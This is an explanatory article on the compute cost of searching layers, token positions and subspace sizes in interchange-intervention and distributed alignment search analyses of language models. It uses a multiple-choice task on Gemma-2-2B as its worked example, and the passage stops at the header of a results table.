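# The cost of searching layers, token positions and subspace sizes in interchange-intervention analysis

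## Interchange interventions and the alignment that has to be found

Interchange-intervention analysis tests whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher writes down a human-readable algorithm and guesses where the network represents one of its intermediate quantities. The researcher then copies the network's internal state at that place from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether such explanations are unique, classes it as a "what-then-where" strategy because the researcher starts with a hypothesis and then searches for its location in the network.

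Most of the compute goes into searching for where to intervene. The most expressive version of the analysis trains a separate alignment at every candidate location, and a large model has many of them. Researchers have found several ways to try fewer locations, but each can exclude the location that matters.

### A grid of vectors

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each token and updates it at each layer. The model's activations form a grid of vectors, with a row for each layer and a column for each token position. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that much of this literature uses, has 26 layers, and each vector contains 2,304 numbers.

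Each layer adds its result to the vector below it instead of replacing it. The running sum, called the residual stream, carries information upward within a column. Information moves between columns through attention, a component of each layer, and in models that generate text it moves only from earlier positions to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the top vector in the last column. A quantity computed in the middle of the prompt therefore has to reach the last column before it can affect the answer, and it may sit at one position in the lower layers and at another in the higher layers.

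### The algorithm and its two variables

The running example is a multiple-choice task from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. A typical prompt reads "A banana is yellow. What color is a banana?" and lists four options: A is gray, B is black, C is white and D is yellow. The correct output is D. The prompt contains the colour, so the task needs no knowledge of fruit.

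The proposed algorithm is called the high-level model, and its intermediate quantities are called causal variables. Here, the algorithm first finds the correct option and stores its position as a number from 1 to 4, called the answer pointer. It then looks up the letter at that position, called the answer token. For the banana prompt, the pointer is 4 and the token is D. A network could get every question right without working this way. For instance, it might match the colour directly to its letter without ever representing a position.

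To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher needs a second prompt. An interchange intervention runs the model on one input, the base, and replaces part of its state with the value that part takes on another input, the source. Here the base is the banana prompt above. In the source, yellow moves to the third place and the letters E, Z, F and L replace A, B, C and D, so the correct output is F.

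In the high-level model the consequences follow by hand:

- Swapping the pointer changes it from 4 to 3. The lookup then runs on the base's own list of letters, where the third letter is C.
- Swapping the answer token inserts F directly. The base contains no option F, but the intervention overrides the lookup.
- With no swap, the output stays D.

The pair thus separates three possibilities with three different letters. Pairs that change only one feature of the prompt separate less:

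| Source prompt | Prediction for a pointer swap | Prediction for a token swap |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow moves to third place, letters stay A to D | C | C |
| Yellow stays fourth, letters become E, Z, F, L | D | L |
| Both changes | C | F |

### The same swap in the network

The researcher first runs the network on the source prompt and stores the vector at a chosen layer and position. During the base run, the researcher replaces the vector at that same layer and position with the stored one, and the remaining layers compute from it. Replacing all 2,304 numbers in the vector is a full-vector swap, which many papers call activation patching.

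If swapping the vector halfway up the last column makes the network output C, that is evidence that the vector held the position of the right option and that the network had not yet looked up the letter. An output of F would suggest that the letter was already present. If the output stays D, either the vector held nothing relevant or later layers recovered the original answer from other columns. At the top of the last column, the output is F whatever algorithm the network follows, because the prediction depends only on that vector. Mueller and colleagues therefore call success there logically guaranteed for the answer token.

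One pair proves little, so researchers run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base and source pairs on which the altered network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For a language model, this usually means that the network's most probable next token is the one the high-level model predicts. Mueller and colleagues first drop every example that the unaltered network gets wrong, since the high-level model is not meant to account for mistakes. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) write in *PLOT* that a high IIA supports the proposed correspondence on the evaluated pairs but does not establish that the network matches the high-level model exactly.

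How to interpret a given IIA also depends on the mix of pairs. A pair is sensitive for a variable if the base and the source differ in that variable's value. The middle row of the table is sensitive for the answer token but not for the pointer, which is 4 in both prompts. On such a pair, a swap that does nothing counts as a success for the pointer. If the three kinds of source in the table come in equal numbers, a useless site scores about a third. Chang and colleagues therefore score sensitive pairs separately from pairs that leave the variable fixed. They warn that a method that has learned nothing can score perfectly on a test set dominated by fixed-variable pairs.

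Sensitivity alone isn't enough either. In the top row of the table, both variables change, but the predicted output is C whichever one is swapped, so success on that row doesn't show which variable the site holds. Mueller and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for the carried one in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. When the sources differed from the base only in the carry, the variable seemed to appear in the middle layers at the last token. But in those pairs the carry correlated perfectly with the tens digit of the answer. With randomly chosen sources the alignment failed completely, and they concluded that the site had probably held the tens digit instead.

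### Variables that lie along a direction

Swapping the full vector at a site moves all the information there, including information unrelated to the variable. One could instead swap only a few neurons (here, single entries of the vector), but there is no particular reason to expect each variable to have its own neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1, and should output true only when both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

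$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

The output is true when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The high-level model is an algorithm that stores *p*, stores *q* and combines them. To test whether the first neuron holds *p*, we use *p* = 0, *q* = 1 as the base and *p* = 1, *q* = 1 as the source. Replacing *p* with its source value in the algorithm gives true. In the network, the first neuron takes its source value of 0.60 while the second keeps its base value of 0.94. The sum of 1.54 is below 1.8, so the network outputs false and the test fails.

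Swapping both neurons would give the correct output for this pair, but only because the two inputs share the same *q*. With *p* = 1, *q* = 0 as the source, a full swap also copies the source's *q* and gives false where the algorithm gives true.

The network does store *p*, but along a direction about 20 degrees from the first neuron's axis, in the plane of its two neurons. The component along this direction, $0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2$, equals *p* up to rounding, whatever *q* is. Swapping only this component changes *p*, leaves *q* alone and gives the predicted output on every pair, so the earlier failure came from the choice of axes.

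Trained networks behave in a similar way. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, both equal or both unequal. They then looked for two variables in the network, one for the equality of each pair. In the first layer, the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons had an IIA of 0.60, while a learned rotation of the layer's 16 neurons gave 1.00. The gap is large, although the 1.00 is somewhat optimistic because these scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs.

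### Learning the direction

The direction in the toy network is visible from its weights. In a language model it isn't, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds it by training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and a number *k* of dimensions, the subspace size. DAS then learns a matrix $R$ with *k* rows, all of length one and at right angles to each other. Each row is a direction in activation space. The swap replaces the base vector by

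$$h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}\left(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}}\right)$$

$R\,h_{\text{source}}$ and $R\,h_{\text{base}}$ are the *k* coordinates of each vector along the learned directions. Their difference is the change needed along those directions, and $R^{\top}$ turns it back into a full-width vector. Everything at right angles to the learned directions keeps its base value. If *k* equals the full width, the formula reduces to a full-vector swap. For the toy network, $R$ is the single row (0.94, 0.34).

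Training needs a target, and the high-level model supplies it. For each pair, the counterfactual label $y^{*}$ is the output of the algorithm after the swap of the variable under test. The loss is the cross-entropy between that label and the output of the altered network:

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(\text{base},\,\text{source})} \log p_R\left(y^{*} \mid \text{base}, \text{source}\right)$$

Here $p_R$ is the probability that the network assigns to the label after the swap with $R$. On the banana pair with both changes, fitting $R$ for the pointer raises the probability of C, while fitting it for the answer token raises the probability of F. The same pair at the same site can therefore lead to two different subspaces. Gradient descent changes only $R$ and leaves the network's weights frozen, because the aim is to find structure that the network already has, not to train it to follow the algorithm.

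$R$ can still be large. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) trained a complete 4,096 by 4,096 rotation, with 16.8 million parameters, for the seven-billion-parameter model Alpaca. Mueller and colleagues learn only the *k* rows they swap. For the answer pointer they set *k* to 16, which means learning about 37,000 parameters on Gemma-2-2B.

On that model, their full-vector swaps for the pointer reached an IIA of 77% at the best layer and averaged 44% across layers, while DAS reached 93% and averaged 77%. They attribute the full-vector swap's low average to the two variables occupying the same features, so that swapping the whole vector swaps both. The multiple-choice task has only about a hundred training examples, so small differences in its scores are weak evidence, but these differences aren't small.

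### Testing a site and fitting one

A site is a layer and a token position, together with the coordinates or subspace to be swapped there. Once the researcher knows the subspace, testing the site takes little compute. Each base-source pair needs one run on the source and one altered forward pass on the base. A single source run produces the vectors for every layer and position, so they can be stored and reused for every site. A full-vector swap can always be tested this way because it doesn't require learning a subspace.

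A fit, meaning one training run of DAS for one variable at one layer, position and subspace size, takes much more computation. Each step requires a forward pass with the current $R$ and a backward pass from the output down to the site, and training goes through the pairs repeatedly. For the multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues made 8 passes over roughly 300 examples, so a single fit took about 2,400 forward passes and as many backward passes. A full-vector test on the same examples would take about 300 altered forward passes. For a set of school science questions with the same two variables, they made 2 passes over about 9,000 examples with Gemma.

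A full-vector swap takes less compute than a fit but does not replace it. The swap measures the effect of replacing the whole vector, whereas the hypothesis concerns one variable, which may occupy 16 of the vector's 2,304 dimensions. A site can do badly under a full-vector swap and well after a fit, as happened with the pointer in many of Gemma's layers.

Gradient descent finds the directions within a site but does not choose the site. Geiger and colleagues list the location and the subspace size as settings left to the researcher, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still notes that standard DAS needs a manual search over the number of dimensions. For the multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues try every layer but only two hand-picked positions, the last token and the letter of the correct option. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which proposes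 a newer way to learn the subspace, also takes the best of the benchmark's fixed positions at each layer.

A wrong choice can hide a variable completely. In the equality network, the same training procedure reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, 0.57 in the second and 0.50, which is chance, in the third. A researcher who fitted only the third layer would have seen no sign that the network computes the two equalities.

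## How the number of fits multiplies

In the equality network, fitting the wrong layer hid both variables. The sure way to avoid that mistake is to fit every layer, and that network has only three. Gemma-2-2B has 26, and at each one the researcher must also choose a token position and a subspace size. If DAS runs once for every combination, the number of fits is

$$N = V \times L \times P \times K \times S$$

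where $V$ is the number of causal variables, $L$ the number of layers, $P$ the number of token positions, $K$ the number of subspace sizes and $S$ the number of random seeds.

### Why each choice needs its own fit

Each fit produces one matrix $R$ for one site. The directions that carry a variable in one layer may not carry it in the next, and an $R$ trained at the last token position may not work at other positions. A search therefore needs separate fits for each combination of layer and position.

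Testing several variables multiplies the number of fits because each variable has its own counterfactual labels. A researcher can avoid the extra fits by training one rotation for several variables and giving each variable its own block of coordinates, but that makes the fit harder. Wu and colleagues compared the two options on Alpaca, with a task that asks whether an amount of money lies between two bounds. The best IIA was 0.90 when they fitted only the check against the lower bound, and 0.86 when they fitted both checks together.

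DAS needs a new fit for each subspace size, because smaller subspaces can't be read off a larger one. The swap depends only on the subspace that the rows of $R$ span, so rotating the rows among themselves changes neither the swap nor the loss. The rows of a 32-dimensional fit are therefore in no particular order, and there is no rule for picking the best 16.

The result of a fit can depend on the random seed, because $R$ starts from a random matrix and gradient descent can settle in a local optimum. Geiger et al. and Wu et al. both ran three seeds and kept the best result, which triples the number of fits.

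### 520 fits at one token position

Chang and colleagues ran the whole grid on Gemma-2-2B as the baseline for their own cheaper method. They used the multiple-choice task with its two variables, all 26 layers, and ten subspace sizes from 16 to 1,152, which is half the width of the vector. They searched only the final token. One run of the grid therefore takes 2 × 26 × 10 = 520 fits.

On NVIDIA A40 GPUs, a run took 509.6 minutes on average over five seeds, or about 59 seconds per fit. This includes scoring every fitted subspace on separate calibration pairs and testing the selected ones, so training alone took slightly less. In one of the five runs, the search selected 2 of the 520 fits, one at layer 17 with 32 dimensions for the answer pointer and one at layer 20 with 512 dimensions for the answer token.

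The same authors used a laptop to run exhaustive DAS on two much smaller networks. One performs an equality task, like the network in the previous section. The other is a recurrent network that adds two four-bit numbers by updating a single vector over four timesteps, so the candidate locations are timesteps instead of layers.

| Network | Variables × places × sizes | Fits | Time for one search | Time per fit |
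|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, three layers of 16 neurons | 2 × 3 × 16 | 96 | 184 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Four-bit addition, 16 neurons | 3 × 4 × 5 | 60 | 55 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Gemma-2-2B, final token | 2 × 26 × 10 | 520 | 509.6 minutes | 59 seconds |

Between the equality network and Gemma, the number of fits grows about fivefold and the running time about 166-fold. Most of the increase in running time comes from each fit taking longer, even though the Gemma runs used far better hardware.

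The grid on Gemma is also sparse, covering 10 of the 2,304 possible sizes. Trying all of them at the final token would take 119,808 fits, or about 82 days on one GPU at the same speed. Wu and colleagues point out that for a vector of 1,024 numbers, DAS should in principle run for every size from 1 to 1,024, but researchers pick a few and risk missing real structure.

### Adding the other positions

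A variable may not be at the final token. Suppose the prompt has 60 tokens and the researcher applies the same grid to all of them. That requires 60 × 520 = 31,200 fits, which at 59 seconds each would take about 21 days on one A40. This is a calculated estimate for a single seed, and it assumes that a fit takes the same time at every position.

The count also assumes that the vector is taken from the source and inserted into the base at the same position. This works when the two prompts match token by token. In the multiple-choice task, however, the correct option can be in a different place in the source than in the base. A swap at the letter of the correct option in the base would then use the vector from the letter of a wrong option in the source.

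A researcher who already suspects that the letter of the correct option matters can write a rule that finds it in each prompt, which keeps $P$ small. Without such a rule, every source position must be paired with every base position, and the factor $P$ becomes $P^2$. For 60 tokens, that gives 3,600 pairs and 1.87 million fits, or about three and a half years on one GPU. The total includes many absurd pairs, which the formula cannot exclude.

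### What one fit costs

The compute needed for a fit is roughly that of one forward and one backward pass, multiplied by the number of pairs and the number of epochs (passes through the training pairs).

For each fit on Gemma, Chang and colleagues used 200 pairs for up to 100 epochs, which is at most 20,000 altered forward passes and as many backward passes. Wu and colleagues used 20,000 pairs for 3 epochs on Alpaca, or 60,000 passes of each kind. With 64 pairs per update, that is about 940 updates of $R$. One fit took about an hour and a half on an A100, a faster GPU than the A40. This is roughly 90 times as long as a fit on Gemma. Alpaca has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma, and its prompts in this task were at least 80 tokens long.

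The study in "Interpretability at Scale" took about two weeks on 16 A100s, enough time for about 3,600 fits, even though the researchers had already greatly reduced the grid. They searched only 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers and only the positions from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, plus one earlier position as a control. They also used a version of DAS that learns the subspace size during training, so they didn't need a separate fit for each size. Covering all 32 layers and 80 positions with three seeds would take 7,680 fits, or about 480 GPU-days, for each high-level model, and they tested four models.

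The size of $R$ adds a cost of its own, mainly in memory. A complete rotation of a vector with $d$ numbers has $d^2$ parameters:

- 5.3 million for Gemma-2-2B, where $d$ is 2,304
- 16.8 million for Alpaca, where $d$ is 4,096
- 205 million for Bloom-176B, an older open model with vectors of 14,336 numbers

Wu and colleagues explain that a rotation matrix takes more resources to train than an ordinary weight matrix of the same size. The PyTorch routine that keeps its rows at right angles computes a matrix exponential, which requires storing several copies of the matrix. They judged a single rotation over ten tokens, with 1.6 billion parameters, too large for an A100 GPU. Geiger and colleagues had examined only one token position in BERT because a rotation across all tokens would have been too large, even though BERT, an older language model from Google, has vectors of only 768 numbers.

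Learning only the $k$ swapped rows reduces memory use, but it shortens the fit much less than expected from the smaller parameter count, because every training step still goes through the frozen network.

Sweeping all 26 layers and 60 positions with full-vector swaps on 200 pairs takes 312,000 altered forward passes, and the researcher can compare the same outputs with the predictions for either variable. The 31,200 fits could take up to 624 million forward passes and as many backward passes, so replacing even part of the fitting with full-vector swaps saves a great deal of computation.

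### Longer prompts cost more than proportionally

Prompt length enters the total twice. A prompt of $T$ tokens has $T$ positions to fit, and each training step has to process all $T$ tokens. Writing out both effects gives

$$\text{total cost} \propto V L K S \times T \times \left(aT + bT^2\right)$$

The term $aT$ is the work that each token needs on its own. The term $bT^2$ comes from attention, which compares each token with the ones before it. The total grows with the square of the prompt length even without the attention term, and with the cube when attention dominates. Pairing every source position with every base position multiplies either total by another factor of $T$.

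Doubling the prompt from 60 to 120 tokens increases the time from 21 GPU-days to at least 85. At 1,000 tokens, a modest length for a document or conversation, the same grid would take about 16 GPU-years, not counting the extra time for attention. For very short prompts, the time can grow more slowly at first, because a GPU that isn't fully occupied can process extra tokens in the same time.

### What engineering can save

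Some of the computation in a fit is repeated, and a careful implementation can avoid the repetition without dropping any site from the search. The estimates here count arithmetic operations, based on the structure of the transformer. Running times also depend on the hardware.

Every fit can reuse the stored source vectors, as with full-vector swaps, because they don't depend on $R$. For a 60-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the vectors at all layers and positions take up about 7 megabytes at two bytes per number, so 200 source prompts need about 1.4 gigabytes. The base run below the altered layer doesn't depend on $R$ either, so storing it lets each training step start at the site. Everything above the site must be recomputed at each step because $R$ changes.

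Averaged over all layers, the intervention site lies halfway up the network. Running both prompts in full at each step takes two forward passes and half a backward pass, whereas using stored vectors takes half a forward pass and half a backward pass. When the weights are frozen, a backward pass through a layer takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so storing the vectors reduces the average work per step from about 2.5 passes to 1.

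A similar saving applies across token positions. A swap leaves every column to its left unchanged, so the altered run can reuse those columns from the base run. In a 60-token prompt, a swap at the first token requires recomputing all 60 columns, while a swap at the last requires recomputing only one. Swapping at each position in turn requires recomputing $T(T+1)/2$ columns for a prompt of $T$ tokens, or 1,830 instead of 3,600 when $T$ is 60. This again roughly halves the work, but the work still grows quadratically with prompt length.

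Together these measures reduce the arithmetic for the full grid about fivefold. If the code behind the 59-second fits used none of them, the 21 GPU-days could fall to around four. If it already reused the columns to the left, 21 days is an underestimate, because fits at earlier positions would take longer than those at the final token.

In the multiple-choice pairs that Chang and colleagues built, base and source ask the same question and differ only in the options. The two runs produce identical vectors at every position before the first difference, so swapping them there has no effect. The researcher can also skip those positions without missing a relevant site.

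Because the network's weights stay frozen, one batch can hold copies of the base prompt for several sites, each with its own $R$. Batching them uses the GPU more fully and shortens the run time, but doesn't reduce the number of operations. The fits are also independent, so 100 GPUs could finish all 31,200 in about five hours, but they would still use 21 GPU-days. Chang and colleagues list batching and activation caching among the engineering work that even their less compute-intensive method will need on larger models.

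### Choosing neurons one at a time

The formula counts one fit per subspace size because gradient descent chooses the directions. Before DAS, researchers aligned each variable with a set of neurons and tested the sets one after another. No training is necessary for that, but the number of sets is enormous. A layer with $n$ neurons contains

$$\binom{n}{m} = \frac{n!}{m!\,(n-m)!}$$

different sets of $m$ neurons.

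Geiger and colleagues estimated how long an exhaustive search of a single layer would take. With 32 neurons and sets of 16, there are about 600 million candidates, and at roughly one second per test the search would take 19 years. For BERT, with sets of 32 out of 768, there are about $4 \times 10^{56}$ candidates and the estimated time is $2 \times 10^{58}$ seconds. In Gemma's wider vector, there are about $3 \times 10^{40}$ candidates even with sets of 16.

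They instead searched over windows of adjacent neurons. Searching 32 windows in the small network took 31 seconds. For BERT, searching five windows, starting at positions 0, 64, 128, 256 and 512 of the vector, took 198 seconds. DAS took 502 and 1,105 seconds on the same two tasks, which is slower than these limited searches but far faster than a complete search would be. The windows are also an arbitrary sample. The numbering of neurons usually has no meaning, so a variable can depend on neurons 3 and 700, which no window of moderate size contains together.

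Every set of neurons corresponds to a possible $R$ whose rows each contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A single fit therefore searches a space that includes all $3 \times 10^{40}$ sets and every subspace between them, and its running time doesn't depend on the number of sets.

### Hardness results for circuit discovery

A search can be easy even when the number of candidates is huge. A road network has an enormous number of possible routes, but a navigation program finds the shortest one in moments because it doesn't have to list them all. The difficulty of a search in interpretability depends on whether a comparable algorithm exists.

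Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to search for circuits, the parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. They used classical complexity theory, which examines how running time grows with the size of a problem. They also used parameterized complexity theory, which examines whether a hard problem becomes manageable when some quantity, such as the size of the circuit, stays small. They found that many forms of this search are intractable, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

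Settling for a nearly optimal circuit may not help. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, report a proof that working out a network's circuits is inapproximable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result close to the best one. They add that the problem would remain hard even if all the practical obstacles disappeared.

Researchers who look for circuits use heuristics instead. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one that starts with the entire network and goes through its connections in order, deleting each one whose removal leaves performance intact. The number of tests grows with the number of connections rather than the number of possible circuits. But the procedure can delete backup components, which become active only once the main component is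 gone.

These results apply only partly to alignment search. The number of fits in a grid of single sites is a product, so doubling the number of layers doubles it. This is an easy problem by the standards of complexity theory, and 31,200 fits take a lot of compute but are possible to finish. The search starts to resemble circuit discovery when the researcher has to choose a subset, such as a set of neurons within a vector or a set of sites that carry the variable jointly. A 60-token prompt in Gemma has 1,560 combinations of layer and position, which already form 1.2 million pairs.

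Even for subsets, the hardness proofs for circuits don't automatically apply to alignments, because an alignment links a variable to part of a network, while a circuit is a part that reproduces a behaviour. Extending the proofs would require showing that a fast method for finding alignments could also solve the circuit problem. The proofs also concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to search. In the first layer of the equality network, for example, ordinary gradient descent found a rotation with an IIA of 1.00.

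DAS keeps its running time fixed by not guaranteeing that it finds the best subspace. Wu and colleagues warn that training can get stuck in a local optimum, and that failing to find an alignment doesn't prove that the network lacks one. Completing all 31,200 fits could therefore still miss a site.

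## Choosing how many dimensions to swap

The grid for Gemma tries ten subspace sizes at every site. Trying only one would reduce the number of fits from 520 to 52 at the final token, and from 31,200 to 3,120 for a 60-token prompt. How safe this reduction is depends on how much the result of a fit changes with subspace size.

### Too few dimensions and too many

The number of values a variable can take gives a rough idea of the smallest subspace size that works. Suppose the network represents each value by a fixed point in activation space. Two points differ along one direction, so a variable that is either true or false needs one dimension. The answer pointer has four values, and four points span at most three dimensions. The answer token can be any of 26 letters, which span at most 25. Swapping a smaller subspace may fail to turn some values into others. In a real network, the points also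 shift with the rest of the prompt, so a variable may need more dimensions.

Each added dimension can copy more of the source into the base, until a full-vector swap copies everything. A test detects the extra copying only if it also checks that the swap leaves other information unchanged.

Mueller and colleagues include a task with such a test in their benchmark. It comes from RAVEL, a dataset for separating the attributes of an entity, and here the entities are cities. The variables are a city's country, continent and language, and a typical prompt is "Paris is on the continent of". If the source is about Tokyo, swapping the continent should change the answer to Asia. When the prompt asks for the language of Paris, the same swap should leave the answer as French. RAVEL has a score for each requirement:

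- The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the source's value.
- The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer keeps the base's value.

A swap that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, and a swap that replaces everything about the city has the opposite scores. Mueller and colleagues balance the prompts so that half ask about the target attribute, which makes their IIA the average of the two scores. Both of these useless swaps therefore get about 50%. On Gemma, full-vector swaps averaged 45 to 49% across layers for the three attributes. DAS averaged 57 to 75% with 288 dimensions, an eighth of the vector.

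The multiple-choice task is a weaker check on large subspaces because it sets no upper limit on the size of the answer token's subspace. If a subspace for the pointer also carries the answer token, the error shows up on pairs that change both the position and the letters, where the network outputs F instead of C. But when the answer token is swapped, the predicted output is always the source's own answer, so copying the whole vector gives the right result on every pair once the vector contains the letter. At the best layer, full-vector swaps reached 100% for the answer token, against 97% for DAS.

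### Trying a list of sizes

Mueller and colleagues set the sizes by hand. They used 16 dimensions for the pointer and 1,152 for the answer token, reasoning that token embeddings need a higher-dimensional space. Chang and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64, 96, 128, 256, 512, 768, 1,024 and 1,152 dimensions for both variables and kept the best.

The large gaps in the list may matter little. Suppose a fit with 32 dimensions works. Adding another row to $R$ changes nothing if the base and source don't differ along it, or if later layers ignore the difference. Chang and colleagues trained on 200 pairs, whose differences span at most 200 of the 2,304 dimensions. That leaves more than 2,000 further rows at right angles to both these differences and the first 32 rows, and adding any number of them doesn't change the training loss.

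Such rows can still affect new pairs, and gradient descent may not find them. But the training pairs alone give no reason to prefer 32 dimensions to 320. As the size grows, IIA should rise, stay level over a wide range, and then fall if the task penalises copying too much. Trying a list of sizes works if at least one falls in the level range.

Skipping sizes is riskier in small networks. Chang and colleagues tried every size from 1 to 16 in the equality network, and in one run the best size for one of the variables was 10. For the addition network, whose vector is also 16 numbers wide, they tried only 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. On the equality network, that list would have skipped 10, and the next size above 8 would have been 16, which swaps the full vector.

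### Using a single dimension

Some researchers avoid searching over subspace sizes by always swapping one dimension. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, did this when studying whether models process grammar the same way across fifteen languages. One of their variables is whether a subject is singular or plural. The base might begin "The man near the cabinet" and the source "The men near the cabinet", so a successful swap changes the next word from "is" to "are".

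They trained a direction at every layer and every position in the sentence template. Each fit took 100 steps with four pairs per step, or 400 altered forward passes, compared with up to 20,000 for the fits on Gemma. Because they tried only one subspace size and kept the fits this short, they could cover four models and three grammatical constructions without skipping any layers.

Directions trained in one language also worked in others, and more strongly than on control tasks. One control kept the sentence but replaced the two verb forms with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". These results are good evidence that one dimension can carry much of a two-valued grammatical feature. However, the measure was how far the swap shifted probability from the base input's word to the source input's, and that shift can be large even if the direction captures only part of the variable. The subspace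 size was fixed at one, so the results also don't show how much a second dimension would add.

Swapping only one dimension is riskier for variables with more values. It works for the answer pointer only if later layers can read all four positions from a single number. If the network arranges the positions like the corners of a tetrahedron, a one-dimensional fit can do badly even at the right layer and token position, and the researcher may discard the site.

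### Learning the size with Boundless DAS

Gradient descent can't adjust the size in ordinary DAS because the size is a whole number. Wu and colleagues solve this with Boundless DAS, the version they used on Alpaca. It trains a complete rotation of the vector and numbers the rotated coordinates from 1 to $d$. Each variable gets a stretch of consecutive coordinates with two boundaries, $b_{\text{low}}$ and $b_{\text{high}}$, which can take fractional values. Coordinate $i$ has the mask value

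$$m_i = \sigma\left(\frac{i - b_{\text{low}}}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\left(\frac{b_{\text{high}} - i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the mask is close to 1 well inside the stretch and close to 0 well outside it. The swap then moves each coordinate part of the way from its base value to its source value:

$$h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}\left(m \circ (R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}})\right)$$

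Here $\circ$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Because the mask changes smoothly with the boundaries, gradient descent can train the boundaries and $R$ together, using the same cross-entropy loss as before.

The temperature $\beta$ controls how sharp the edges are. For a stretch from 0 to 200 and a temperature of 50, coordinates 100, 200 and 300 have mask values of 0.78, 0.49 and 0.12. At a temperature of 1, the values are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.00. Wu and colleagues lower, or anneal, the temperature during training, so the boundaries can move easily at first and the partial swap gradually becomes an ordinary one. For evaluation, they set every mask value to 0 or 1, which gives a DAS subspace with a definite size.

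### What Boundless DAS saves

Wu and colleagues describe the reduction in fits as going from $O(n \times m)$ to $O(m)$, where $n$ is the width of the vector and $m$ is the number of variables. This is correct for a single layer and position, where ordinary DAS would need a fit for every combination of size and variable, while Boundless DAS needs one for every variable. But the expression leaves out layers and positions. Boundless DAS reduces $K$ to 1 in the formula for the number of fits but doesn't change $L$, $P$ or $S$, and the map of Alpaca still required separate training at every layer and position it covers.

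In practice, Boundless DAS also reduces the number of fits by less than a factor of $n$, because researchers don't try every size. Compared with the ten-size grid on Gemma, it reduces the number tenfold. Each of its fits needs more memory, because it trains a complete rotation instead of only the swapped rows.

The method could help more when several variables share a rotation, because a grid search would have to try combinations of sizes. Two variables in Gemma's vector allow about 2.65 million combinations. Wu and colleagues trained a shared rotation for Alpaca's lower-bound and upper-bound checks, but for simplicity they made both variables the same size, which left only one size to learn.

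Equal widths are reasonable for two similar checks. They may suit the multiple-choice variables less well, since one exhaustive search selected 16 times as many dimensions for the answer token as for the pointer. A common width works only if it is large enough for one variable without being too large for the other. Requiring equal widths may also have contributed to the lower IIA when Wu and colleagues fitted both of Alpaca's checks together, although the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the general difficulty of fitting two variables at once.

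### Widths that shrink to zero

Wu and colleagues sampled 100 runs to see what widths training produces. In the successful runs, each variable ended up with 5 to 10% of the space, which is about 205 to 410 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions. IIA levelled off early and stayed stable while the width continued to shrink. This fits the idea that many sizes work about equally well.

An alignment counts as "successful" here if its width didn't shrink to zero, regardless of its IIA, so the 5 to 10% doesn't measure how much space the most accurate alignments need. It isn't a minimum either, because the variables in the best-supported algorithms for Alpaca are true-or-false checks, each of which could in principle occupy a single dimension.

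When the width shrinks to zero, the swap does nothing. Wu and colleagues interpret this as their method finding no significant causal role at the site. The variable may be absent, or training may have reached a poor local optimum. Recovering late in training is difficult because, at a low temperature, moving a boundary changes the mask only at nearby coordinates, and coordinates far outside the stretch receive almost no gradient.

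A grid offers some protection against this because fitting ten sizes gives ten attempts, each from a different starting point. On average, a random 16-dimensional subspace contains 0.7% of the squared difference between base and source, so training starts with almost no swap. A random subspace of 1,152 dimensions contains half. If one fit gets stuck, a fit at another size may still find the variable. A single run of Boundless DAS is only one attempt. Running three seeds, as Wu and colleagues did, restores some of the extra attempts, but a ten-size grid with one seed then takes only about three times as much training.

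### Masks over fixed features

A researcher can also learn a size without learning a rotation. In differential binary masking (DBM), the researcher chooses a set of features in advance and trains only a mask value for each one. Mueller and colleagues lower the temperature from 1.0 to 0.01 during training so that each mask value approaches 0 or 1. The size is the number of features with a mask value of 1. Unlike the coordinates in Boundless DAS, these features don't have to be consecutive.

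The features can be the vector's own neurons, which means training only 2,304 values for Gemma. They can also be principal components, directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Or they can come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

Mueller and colleagues compared these choices with DAS on Gemma. The table gives the average IIA across layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

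| Method | Answer pointer | Answer token | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
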